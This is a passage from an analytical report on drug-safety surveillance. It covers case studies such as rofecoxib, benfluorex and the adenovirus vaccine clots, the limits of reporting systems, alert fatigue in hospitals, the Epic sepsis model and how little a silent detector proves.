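| Chance that the drug caused a given case | 99% | 33% |
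| Share of cases that doctors report | 6% | 0.1% |
| Reports received | 6 | 15 |
| Reports expected from the rest of the database | 0.02 | 20 |

A doctor who sees liver failure in a healthy 40-year-old will look for an unusual cause, but a heart attack in a 70-year-old smoker with arthritis already has an explanation, which would be correct in two cases out of three. Few doctors will therefore report the heart attacks. The reports that do arrive are compared with an expected count based on heart attacks reported for every other drug, and masking can raise that count further. The liver failure would raise an alert under most of the usual rules, while heart attacks would be reported less often than expected.

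Better reporting would only partly help. If doctors reported every heart attack in patients on any drug, the ratio for this drug would still be only about 1.5, below the usual PRR threshold of 2. When rofecoxib left the market in 2004, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre told the trade press that difficulty with very common events was "a feature of any adverse event reporting system" (Pink Sheet, *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx*, 2004).

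### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but that more people taking it had heart attacks. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, give the heart attack rates as 0.5% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, or about 20 people and 4 people if the groups were equal in size. The FDA had these results in June 2000.

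VIGOR had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents. In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible cardiovascular events with rofecoxib but required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Warnings about heart attack and stroke were added in April 2002.

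Placebo-controlled trials could have settled the argument about naproxen much sooner. The medical news site HCPLive described a later analysis that pooled these trials in order of completion. By June 2001, patients on rofecoxib had a 35% higher risk of a clot-related event or death than those on placebo, and by September 2004 the figure was 43%. Researchers could have found this with existing methods by pooling the results as they came in.

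Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, after another placebo-controlled trial found about 1.9 times the risk of cardiovascular events. Karha and Topol (2004), in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, called this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, report that more than 80 million people had taken the drug and estimate that it may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That estimate is probably much too high, because it applies the excess risk from the final trial to every user, and many people took the drug only when they were in pain.

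Case reports gave little warning of heart attacks with rofecoxib. The earliest report of an acute heart attack with the drug that Patadia and colleagues found in VigiBase dated from the last quarter of 2003. The drug-event pair crossed the alert threshold, an EB05 of 2, in the last quarter of 2004, just after the drug was withdrawn. Many more reports followed, and the EB05 eventually passed 48. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% described heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Publicity and lawsuits probably prompted many of these reports.

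That search may make VigiBase look worse than it was. It used three narrow MedDRA terms and left out the plain term "myocardial infarction", which many reporters would have chosen. The FDA's reports of February 2001 also suggest that its staff had some cases to examine by then. Even so, the case reports did not raise a statistical alert in time. The more serious failure came afterwards, when Merck and the FDA had evidence from a randomised trial for more than four years before the drug was withdrawn.

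### Benfluorex and heart valves

The French company Servier sold benfluorex, under the name Mediator, from 1976. Doctors prescribed it for high blood fats and for overweight people with diabetes, and often just as an appetite suppressant. The body converts both benfluorex and the slimming drug fenfluramine into norfenfluramine. Companies withdrew fenfluramine around the world in 1997, after American doctors linked it to leaking heart valves. Benfluorex stayed on sale in France for another 12 years.

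French authorities knew that benfluorex was related to appetite suppressants. In 1995, as part of a crackdown on those drugs, they banned pharmacists from using it in medicines they mixed themselves. In 1999, a cardiologist in Marseille reported a case of heart valve disease in a patient taking benfluorex. Spanish doctors published another case in 2003, and the drug left the Spanish market that year.

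The evidence that ended French sales of benfluorex came largely from one doctor, Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest who began looking for cases in 2007. She and her colleagues compared 27 patients who had an unexplained leak in the mitral valve with 54 patients whose leak had a known cause. Nineteen of the 27 had taken the drug, against 3 of the 54, an odds ratio of about 40 before adjustment for other differences. The national health insurer then checked its records on about a million people with diabetes, about 43,000 of whom had taken benfluorex. Those patients were about three times as likely as the others to enter hospital with a leaking valve and about four times as likely to need valve surgery. France suspended sales in November 2009.

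By then about five million people had taken benfluorex, and estimates of the deaths range from about 500 to 2,000. Some of the delay was a failure to detect the harm, because valve disease develops slowly and has other causes, and a doctor who thought of benfluorex as a diabetes drug had no reason to connect it with the disease. But from 1999 the authorities had a warning from a closely related drug, a known mechanism and a case in a patient. Government inspectors concluded in 2011 that France could have withdrawn the drug in 1999. A Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter in 2021, and fined the French medicines agency for its delay.

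### Clots after adenovirus COVID-19 vaccines

The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine uses a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells. The EU authorised it on 29 January 2021. Within weeks, doctors in several European countries saw recently vaccinated people, many of them young and healthy, with blood clots in uncommon places such as the veins that drain the brain. These patients also had very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, and the combination was so unusual that doctors looked for a cause.

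Austria stopped using one batch on 7 March and Denmark paused the vaccine on 11 March. The European Medicines Agency then compared reported cases with the number that would normally occur. Among vaccinated people under 50, it expected 1.35 cases of clots in the brain's veins by 16 March and had received reports of 12. If the background rate was right, the probability of 12 or more cases by chance was about 1 in 45 million.

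This comparison was much stronger than a disproportionality score because the authorities knew roughly how many people had received the vaccine. Publicity can make doctors report a larger share of cases, but if the vaccine had been harmless, even perfect reporting would have produced only one or two reports. The main weakness was the background rate, since doctors who look harder for a rare condition will diagnose more of it.

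On 7 April the agency concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. It had reviewed 86 cases in detail, 18 of them fatal, from a period in which about 25 million people had received the vaccine. Two days later, German and Norwegian teams published evidence that platelet-activating antibodies caused the clots. On 13 April, US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus, after six cases among about 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

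Detection and action both worked here, and a European warning came 68 days after authorisation. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the illness was rare and striking, it appeared within a few weeks of an injection with a recorded date, and the whole medical profession was watching. The pauses also left people who missed a vaccination exposed to COVID-19.

### From first report to withdrawal

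Few harms move from first report to regulatory action that quickly. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that companies or regulators withdrew, almost all between 1953 and 2013. It records when each drug went on sale, when someone first reported the reaction that led to its withdrawal and when the first country withdrew it.

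| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

For all the drugs, the interquartile range of the time from first report to withdrawal was 1 to 15 years. First reports came sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten among drugs launched after 1960. Drugs with a quick first report did not leave the market any faster after that report.

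Some of the apparent progress on first reports may not be real. The study could include a drug launched in 1960 even if a country took 50 years to withdraw it, but it could include a drug launched in 2000 only if a country withdrew it within 14 years. It therefore misses slow cases among recent drugs, which makes recent intervals look shorter. This bias makes the lack of clear improvement in the time from report to withdrawal, if anything, more worrying.

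Not all of the delay is a failure to act, because one case report seldom proves anything and regulators may have warned doctors or restricted the drug in the meantime. The study did not measure those earlier steps. Yet case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals, so regulators usually did not wait for a formal study. Countries also reached different decisions. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew fewer drugs than countries elsewhere, and usually later than those in Europe or North America.

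### Software that reads health records

Hospitals and general practices record illnesses whether or not anyone suspects a drug, so their records avoid some of the problems of voluntary reporting. Much of the detail is in doctors' notes, which older software could not easily use. In *Leveraging Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Methods*, Golder, Xu and colleagues (2025) found only seven studies that compared information extracted from such notes with another source of safety data. Their search ended in July 2023 and the software in those studies was mostly rule-based, so the results are weak evidence about current language models.

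Searching clinical notes improved most clearly on searching diagnosis codes, the standard labels hospitals use for billing and statistics. In a Dutch intensive care study, 542 admissions involved a serious acute kidney injury, and a drug was recorded as the cause in 18.8% of them, or about 102. A keyword search of the notes flagged all of these cases, while the diagnosis codes flagged none. Another team looked for 40 possible reactions in children taking drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs. Thirteen appeared only in the notes and six were significantly more frequent there, but one was more frequent in the codes. For the other 20, the notes had no clear advantage.

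Software that finds reactions doctors have already written down helps count known harms. To find an unsuspected harm, it has to compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, whether or not a doctor blamed the drug. A Stanford team did this with more than 11 million notes from 1.8 million patients. At the usual statistical threshold, its method found about 11 of 28 known drug reactions (39%) and wrongly flagged about 4 of 165 pairs that the team considered harmless. It reproduced the link between rofecoxib and heart attacks, and the team estimated that harms could be found in notes two years before an official alert. However, these were old cases with known answers, and in live use real reactions would be much rarer than one pair in seven, as they were in this test.

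Two other teams combined notes with FAERS reports. One required a drug-reaction pair to stand out in both sources, which gave a more accurate short list of candidates for three serious conditions. The other used notes on patients with rheumatoid arthritis and found more known reactions from the two sources together than from either alone, but its precision was only about 10%.

The software performed poorly on some tasks. One program had a recall of 80% for opioid overdoses in American records but only 24% for adverse drug reactions. Only one of the seven studies checked its findings in outside data or at more than one site. Golder and colleagues want prospective studies at several sites before anyone deploys such tools widely.

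### Social media

Patients also describe side effects online, often without telling a doctor. WEB-RADR, a project that the EU and drug companies funded from 2014 to 2017, tested whether regulators could use this material. Its researchers collected public posts from Twitter and Facebook, used software to find mentions of drugs and symptoms, and applied disproportionality analysis to those mentions. They checked whether the posts would have revealed reactions that regulators had already confirmed.

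Statistical screening of the Facebook and Twitter posts separated real reactions from false ones about as well as chance, while the same kind of analysis did better in VigiBase. The project advised against using either platform for general signal detection. It saw more promise in narrow topics, such as drug abuse and the use of medicines in pregnancy, which people may discuss more openly online than with a doctor.

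Part of the trouble is probably that posts rarely contain what a reviewer needs, such as the dose, the date of the first symptom and the patient's other illnesses. People also post mainly about a few widely used drugs and about complaints they can feel, such as tiredness or weight gain. Someone whose heart valve is slowly starting to leak has no symptoms to post about. Language models can now read slang and misspellings far better than the software of 2014, but they can't supply facts the patient left out.

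WEB-RADR also built mobile apps that let patients and doctors send ordinary case reports. The apps make reporting easier for people who already suspect a drug, but they can't help when nobody has connected the harm to a drug.

### What automation could have changed

Several teams have used past health records to test how early rofecoxib's link to heart attacks could have been detected. Patadia and colleagues used seven European databases covering about 30 million people and found that, by the third quarter of 2000, the rate of heart attacks was 4.5 times as high during rofecoxib use as without it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records and found a significant link two years after launch with one method and three years after with another. They also cite a Danish study in which the delay was 1.5 or 3.5 years, depending on the method.

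The fastest results are the ones to be most cautious about. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for differences between users and non-users, and their ratio later settled at around 2, so the early figure of 4.5 was probably too high. The faster British method compared each heart patient's drug use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. This removes the effect of stable traits such as sex. But when use of a new drug is growing quickly, people are more likely to be taking it in the later period anyway, so the method overstates the risk. In the first two years, it put the risk at 3.9 times normal, compared with 1.8 times over the whole period. The Danish method that took 1.5 years is designed to correct for such trends, which makes an early signal more believable.

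Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, looked for harm from rofecoxib without needing to know who had taken it. They monitored monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals with CUSUM, a factory quality-control method that adds up deviations from a normal level. The total crossed the alarm threshold in January 2000, eight months after the drug's launch and before VIGOR's results reached the FDA. But they had set the threshold to give one false alarm every 50 months on average, so the chance of a false alarm in the first 13 months of monitoring was about 23%.

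A second rise is more persuasive because it began in November 2000 and ended a month after the withdrawal. But admissions were 18.5% higher while rofecoxib was on sale, an increase that is hard to attribute to rofecoxib and its rival celecoxib alone. Americans filled about 52 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 2001, enough for roughly 4.4 million people at a time if each prescription lasted a month. Even if all of them were among the nearly 80 million Americans over 50, and the drugs doubled their risk, heart attacks in that age group would have risen by only about 6%. Something else probably contributed to the rise, and the alarm would not have identified a painkiller as a possible cause.

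All of these teams also knew which drug and which illness to examine. A live system would have had to pick this pair out of many thousands. If it had, the result would probably have arrived in 2001 or 2002, after VIGOR. The result would have been useful mainly for answering the argument about naproxen, because the health-record studies did not use naproxen patients as the comparison. That might have shortened the delay by two or three years, if the FDA and Merck had accepted from health records the kind of evidence they were slow to accept from a randomised trial.

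Software that linked drugs by their breakdown products could have flagged benfluorex in 1997, when fenfluramine left the market. Someone could later have checked for the risk in the insurer's records, as happened in 2009, but nobody has tested how early those records would have shown it. The authorities already knew that the drugs were related, so an automatic flag would have helped only if someone had been obliged to respond to it. With the vaccines, doctors noticed the pattern before any algorithm detected it, and computers were used mainly to count doses and estimate background rates. Faster automated counts might have saved days or weeks.

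There is much less evidence from actual use than from these reconstructions. The Swiss project comes closest to actual use because it sent real reports to a regulator. Weber and colleagues used diagnosis codes to select, from about 23,500 admissions to four hospitals, those that a drug might have caused. Staff read 814 patient records, at about a minute each, and stopped after confirming and reporting 200 cases, at about eight minutes each. The whole job would have taken one person roughly 40 hours. The hospitals had previously sent an average of 18 reports a year, and the team estimates that the method would find about 500.

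The method selected admissions using simple rules. The team expects language models to take over the search for the suspected drug in discharge letters but did not test this. The team also did not measure whether the extra reports led to any new signal. Of the cases, 28% were acute poisonings with drugs such as sedatives and painkillers, whose dangers are well known. The method would probably have found few of the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, because it selects only admissions that a doctor has already attributed to a drug.

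## Alert volume and alert fatigue

If doctors reported more of the harms they now overlook, reviewers would have more alerts to read in the same amount of time. Figures from the European drug regulator show how few alerts prove useful, and hospital records show how people respond when most alerts are useless.

### The regulator's funnel

In 2025, EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 drug-event pairs in detail and sent 33 signals to the expert committee. The committee considered 60 signals in all and recommended 26 label changes. It had finished with 39 of the signals by the end of the year, and two thirds of those led to a label change. EMA does not break these results down by who sent the signal. If its own 33 signals lead to label changes as often as the rest, they will produce between 14 and 22 changes, or roughly one for every 55 to 85 pairs that staff reviewed in detail.

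The published figures don't include the number of pairs the software screened or the hours staff spent. Candore's 2016 test gives some idea of the first stage: only about one in 10,700 of the pairs that the newer screening method flagged for review became a validated signal. The 1,201 detailed reviews in 2025 amount to five or six per working day for the whole team, though staff also had to go through the software's summaries to choose which pairs to review.

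The number of detailed reviews has fallen by 36% since 2020, when it was 1,888. EMA describes the share that become signals as fairly stable, at about 3%, which suggests that the number of signals fell along with the number of reviews. If staff had only stopped reviewing the least promising pairs, that share should have risen. There may have been fewer signals to find, since the pandemic years were unusual, or the screening may now miss some.

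The EU has also given up one source of alerts. Under a pilot that began in February 2018, drug companies screened EudraVigilance for signals about selected medicines. By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 separate notifications from companies, judged 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU ended the pilot and dropped the requirement to send them. Regulators lose little if companies raise the same concerns in their periodic safety reports.

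### What a lower threshold costs

In the same test, raising the minimum number of reports from three to five lowered recall by five percentage points and raised precision by about four. For every 1,000 known reactions, Candore's percentages imply the following workload:

| Minimum number of reports | Known reactions flagged | Alerts to read | Alerts per known reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 356 | 2,327 | 6.5 |
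| Three | 406 | 3,691 | 9.1 |
| Difference | 50 | 1,364 | 27 |

The looser rule looks only moderately worse on average, but it produces 27 more alerts for each additional reaction it finds. Those alerts may be worthwhile, because a false alert wastes some reading time while a missed reaction can go on injuring patients. But they are worthwhile only if reviewers read them as carefully as the others.

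### Overrides in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a wrong dose. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert and proceed. The software logs each choice, so researchers can measure how doctors respond.

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, gives the same range for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The later review relies on older studies, so override rates may have fallen since, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, also cites rates above 90% for medication alerts. However, the same paper reports that systems that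 issue such alerts have reduced medication errors in hospitals by as much as 81%, so switching them off would do harm.

Many overrides are correct. The December 2025 review describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Staff later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, so a doctor there could have been right to override 44 of 48 alerts.

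A clinician who overrides an alert may still have heeded the warning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 59.6%. In 650 of those overrides, they selected the reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. The log can't show whether they did, and some may have clicked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

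Other alerts are faulty, and staff who override them are working around a software fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several examples. One reminded doctors to check a patient's home medicines, but it appeared if they opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because depression was on the patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for the admission.

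### Inattention or learning

High override rates have two competing explanations. People may grow less attentive as alerts accumulate, until they dismiss them by habit, or they may correctly learn which alerts are useless. The override rate alone is not enough to tell which has happened. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts point to a real danger. A doctor who overrides only the 90 useless alerts makes no mistakes, while one who overrides 90 at random has the same override rate but misses nine of the ten dangers on average.

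There is some evidence for inattention. The December 2025 review cites research by Ancker and others, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them per patient visit. This is only a correlation, and it would also appear if clinicians had learned to discount useless alerts, since visits with many alerts probably have more of those.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert that warns doctors when they prescribe common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose gene variants slow the drugs' breakdown. The number of alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but the override rate stayed between 34% and 40%, with no clear trend. If volume alone dulled attention, the rate should have risen. However, this alert is a small part of the alerts a doctor sees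 in a day, and the extra alerts may have been spread over more doctors.

The same study shows that doctors were selective about which alerts they overrode. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. The published counts imply that they overrode only 37 of 949, or about 4%, for all other patients. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown (30%) than for those with a milder form (39%). Doctors who had stopped reading the alerts would not have overridden them at such different rates. These figures don't show whether the doctors were right, because a patient who has tolerated a painkiller before could still come to harm from it later.

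Both explanations are probably partly true, and they call for different remedies. If doctors ignore an alert because they have learned that it is useless, making it more accurate should win back their attention. If they ignore it because they get too many alerts, hospitals need to remove some, including some that are accurate.

Doctors can also miss harms because they have correctly learned that most alerts don't matter. Suppose that one alert in 50 matters, that all 50 look alike, and that checking each takes three minutes. Checking all 50 to find the one that matters takes two and a half hours. A busy doctor may reasonably decide to spend that time on other patients, and will then miss every alert that matters.

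### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that tries to predict it. Epic, whose health-record system is used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, makes one of the most common programs, the Epic sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

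| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Counting each stay once, the model flagged 18% of all stays, with a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. If clinicians had reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

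Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, all but 183 received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours of it. Staff would have had to follow up about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% also received prompt antibiotics. This implies that about 870 patients were treated late, and that the model flagged 21% of these patients, who most needed it, compared with 39% of those treated promptly. If doctors saw some of the alerts and acted on them, this comparison understates the model's usefulness.

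Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced the problem to how Epic had trained the model. Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

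| Scores included in the test | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the fall may come from having less data early in a stay. But a drug-safety detector's results are similarly inflated when its test includes reports that doctors sent after the official warning.

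Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, and it objected that the Michigan team had used a low threshold. The company said in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. But according to Kamran and colleagues, Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have lowered recall to below 33%.

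In April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations. The model may have become less accurate because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, or the alerts may have been accurate but more than the staff could handle.

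Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. They set each system's alert threshold so that the model would find 60% of sepsis cases. At that level, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

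The score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a single national threshold would miss many cases in some places and produce too many alerts in others. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10–30% of all cases. If they count as missed, recall falls from 60% to 42–54%, although an alert could hardly have come much earlier for them.

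The alerts may also have inflated their own measured accuracy. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

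The estimated workload depends heavily on what researchers count. For the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about six false alerts for every true one when it counted each hospital stay once, and about 24 when it counted every score separately. The first figure describes a system that puts a patient on a watch list once, while the second is closer to what a nurse would experience if the software raised an alert at every high score.

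### Ways to cut the number of alerts

The simplest remedy is to silence repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocked further alerts about a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. If a patient sets off a false alert at noon and shows the first signs of sepsis at three o'clock, the rule blocks any new alert until eight in the evening.

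Hospitals can also sort alerts into tiers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital with three levels of alert:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

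Dropping the reminders would have removed 42% of the alerts and lost only 1.3% of the successes. Attention alone does not explain the differences between levels, because the mandatory alerts presumably left prescribers little choice. Tiering also depends on someone judging correctly in advance which errors are minor. At this hospital, staff had downgraded the alerts about prescriptions for the wrong illness to reminders, which made those prescriptions more likely to go through.

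The academic hospital with 48 alerts per admission replaced its system with a more selective one. Alert volume fell by 75%, which leaves about 12 per admission, and doctors accepted the new alerts more readily. If the new system kept all of the roughly four significant alerts per admission, about a third of its alerts would be significant. But the lower volume and better acceptance don't prove that it kept them all.

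Another approach is to suppress alerts about things people already know. A hospital could block allergy alerts when a patient's record shows that the patient tolerates the drug, but a mistake in the record would then block a warning about a real allergy. A drug regulator could hide alerts for reactions already on the label. In Candore and colleagues' 2021 test, this would have removed 13.6% of the alerts from EMA's method.

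A filter that hid every labelled reaction could miss changes in known risks. Two of the 26 label changes in 2025 concerned what EMA called a new aspect of a known risk, and such a filter could have hidden both. One was a dangerous shortage of white blood cells in patients taking clozapine, which also led to a letter to health professionals. The other was inflammation of the brain after chickenpox vaccines.

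Ranking alerts, as vigiRank does, lets staff work down the list until they run out of time. With vigiRank, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre needed fewer than half as many initial assessments per signal as under its earlier rule. But nobody reads the bottom of the list, and a new harm may be there at first, especially in a country that sends few reports, because vigiRank gives low scores to drug-event pairs with few detailed reports from few countries.

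A fourth method is to have software dismiss alerts that have another explanation. Al-Azzawi, Mahmoud and colleagues designed one such program, which CIOMS describes as an example of AI in signal detection. In *Developing an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Signal Detection in the Food and Drug Administration* (2023), they tested it on FAERS reports about galcanezumab, a drug that prevents migraine. They compared galcanezumab with four other migraine drugs, one at a time, and got 399 statistical alerts.

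Suppose one of these alerts is for constipation, in the comparison with the drug topiramate. The program collects the reports of constipation with either drug and builds a conditional inference tree, a decision tree that uses statistical tests to find which other medicines appear more often in reports for one drug than for the other. If the galcanezumab patients were more often taking an opioid, a person checks the opioid's label. The label lists constipation, so the program removes the reports that mention the opioid and recalculates the ROR. If the lower bound is no longer above 1, the program dismisses the alert.

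The program dismissed 59 of the 399 alerts (15%). For the remaining 340, it also cut the number of galcanezumab reports people would have to read by up to 23%, according to the paper's results section, or up to 26%, according to its abstract. People still had to check the labels, which is one of the slowest parts of the job.

The choice of comparison drug affected the number of alerts more than the tree did. Comparing galcanezumab with amitriptyline, an older and quite different drug, produced 136 alerts, while comparing it with fremanezumab, a closely related drug, produced 22. Using a closely related drug avoids many false alerts because similar patients take both drugs, but it also hides any harm that both cause equally.

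Dismissing alerts in this way can hide real harms. An opioid on the patient's list of medicines may not have caused the constipation, even if the drug's label lists that side effect. If two drugs are dangerous only in combination, the program would remove the reports that could reveal the danger. Removing reports also makes the estimated ROR less certain. Suppose there are 12 reports of an event with the new drug and 48 with the comparison drug, and the ROR is 2.0 with a lower bound of 1.06. If the program removes a quarter of these reports from each group, the ROR is still 2.0, but the lower bound falls to about 0.96 and the alert disappears.

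Al-Azzawi and colleagues tested the tree on simulated data, where it identified the medicine they had planted as the alternative cause in all three scenarios. They did not check whether any of the 59 dismissed alerts was a real reaction. Experts could have read the reports behind those 59 alerts in far less time than the other 340 would take, and that would have given a first estimate of how often the program dismisses a real reaction.

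## False reassurance from a monitor that stays silent

When software dismisses an alert or never raises one, reviewers have nothing to read and may take the silence as a sign of safety. How much it should reassure them depends on how likely an alert would have been if the harm were real.

### How much silence proves

Suppose reviewers put the chance that a drug damages the liver at 10%. They run a detector with a recall of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and it raises no alert. Among 1,000 drugs under the same suspicion, 100 would be harmful, and the detector would miss 50 of them. It would also leave 855 of the 900 harmless drugs unflagged. Of the 905 drugs without an alert, 50 are harmful, so the chance of harm has fallen from 10% to about 5.5%.

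With the same starting suspicion and specificity, other levels of recall give these results:

| Recall | Chance of harm after no alert |
|---|---|
| 26% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The first row is close to the recall that Candore and colleagues measured for EMA's method on reactions identified or confirmed after approval. The Epic sepsis model did no better in the 2021 Michigan test, where 6.6% of all hospital stays involved sepsis, as did 5.4% of the stays without an alert.

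Repeating the test may add little reassurance. If a detector with 50% recall ran every quarter with independent results, four quarters without an alert would bring the chance of harm down to about 0.8%. But a detector that misses a harm because doctors don't report it will probably miss it again next quarter for the same reason, so the chance stays near 5.5%.

### The rule of three

Even if none of 10,000 patients has had a reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that risk, 10,000 patients would produce three cases on average, and the probability of seeing none would be about 5%. When no reactions have been seen, dividing three by the number of patients gives the approximate upper 95% confidence bound on the risk. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

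Before EU approval, a median of 1,787 people had taken an ordinary new medicine. Under the rule, seeing no cases of a side effect in that many people rules out only risks above about 1 in 600. For orphan medicines, the median was 333 people, which puts the limit at 1 in 111.

The bound of 1 in 3,300 also depends on every case being reported. If doctors report only 6% of reactions, as in the median study of under-reporting, 10,000 patients without a report provide only as much evidence as 600 would with full reporting. The bound rises to 1 in 200, so the drug could have injured 50 of the 10,000 without a report. Restoring the original bound would take about 167,000 patients without a report. If doctors report one case in 1,000, the 10,000 patients provide only as much evidence as ten, and we can infer almost nothing about the risk from zero reports.

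### Dabigatran and bleeding

A monitor can also give false reassurance by producing a comparison that looks favourable. In October 2010, the FDA approved dabigatran (Pradaxa), a blood thinner for people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The older treatment was warfarin. Both drugs prevent strokes by making blood clot less easily, so both can cause dangerous bleeding.

In the following months the FDA received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding with dabigatran. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) explains that the agency had expected some reports, but the rate was unusually high and exceeded the rate for warfarin at the time. The agency suspected that the comparison was unfair, because doctors know that warfarin causes bleeding and few bother to report it, while a bleed on a new drug attracts attention.

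To get round this problem, the FDA turned to Mini-Sentinel, the pilot for a network that searches health insurers' records. These records include everyone who fills a prescription, so the FDA could use them to calculate rates. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Mini Sentinel Modular Program Report*, on 1 August 2012 the FDA sent the organisations holding the data a standard program that covered the period from dabigatran's approval to the end of 2011.

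The program selected people diagnosed with atrial fibrillation who had started one of the two drugs. They had to have been insured for the six months before starting the drug, with no record of a blood thinner or a bleed in that time. The program then counted hospital diagnosis codes for bleeding in the gut or inside the skull.
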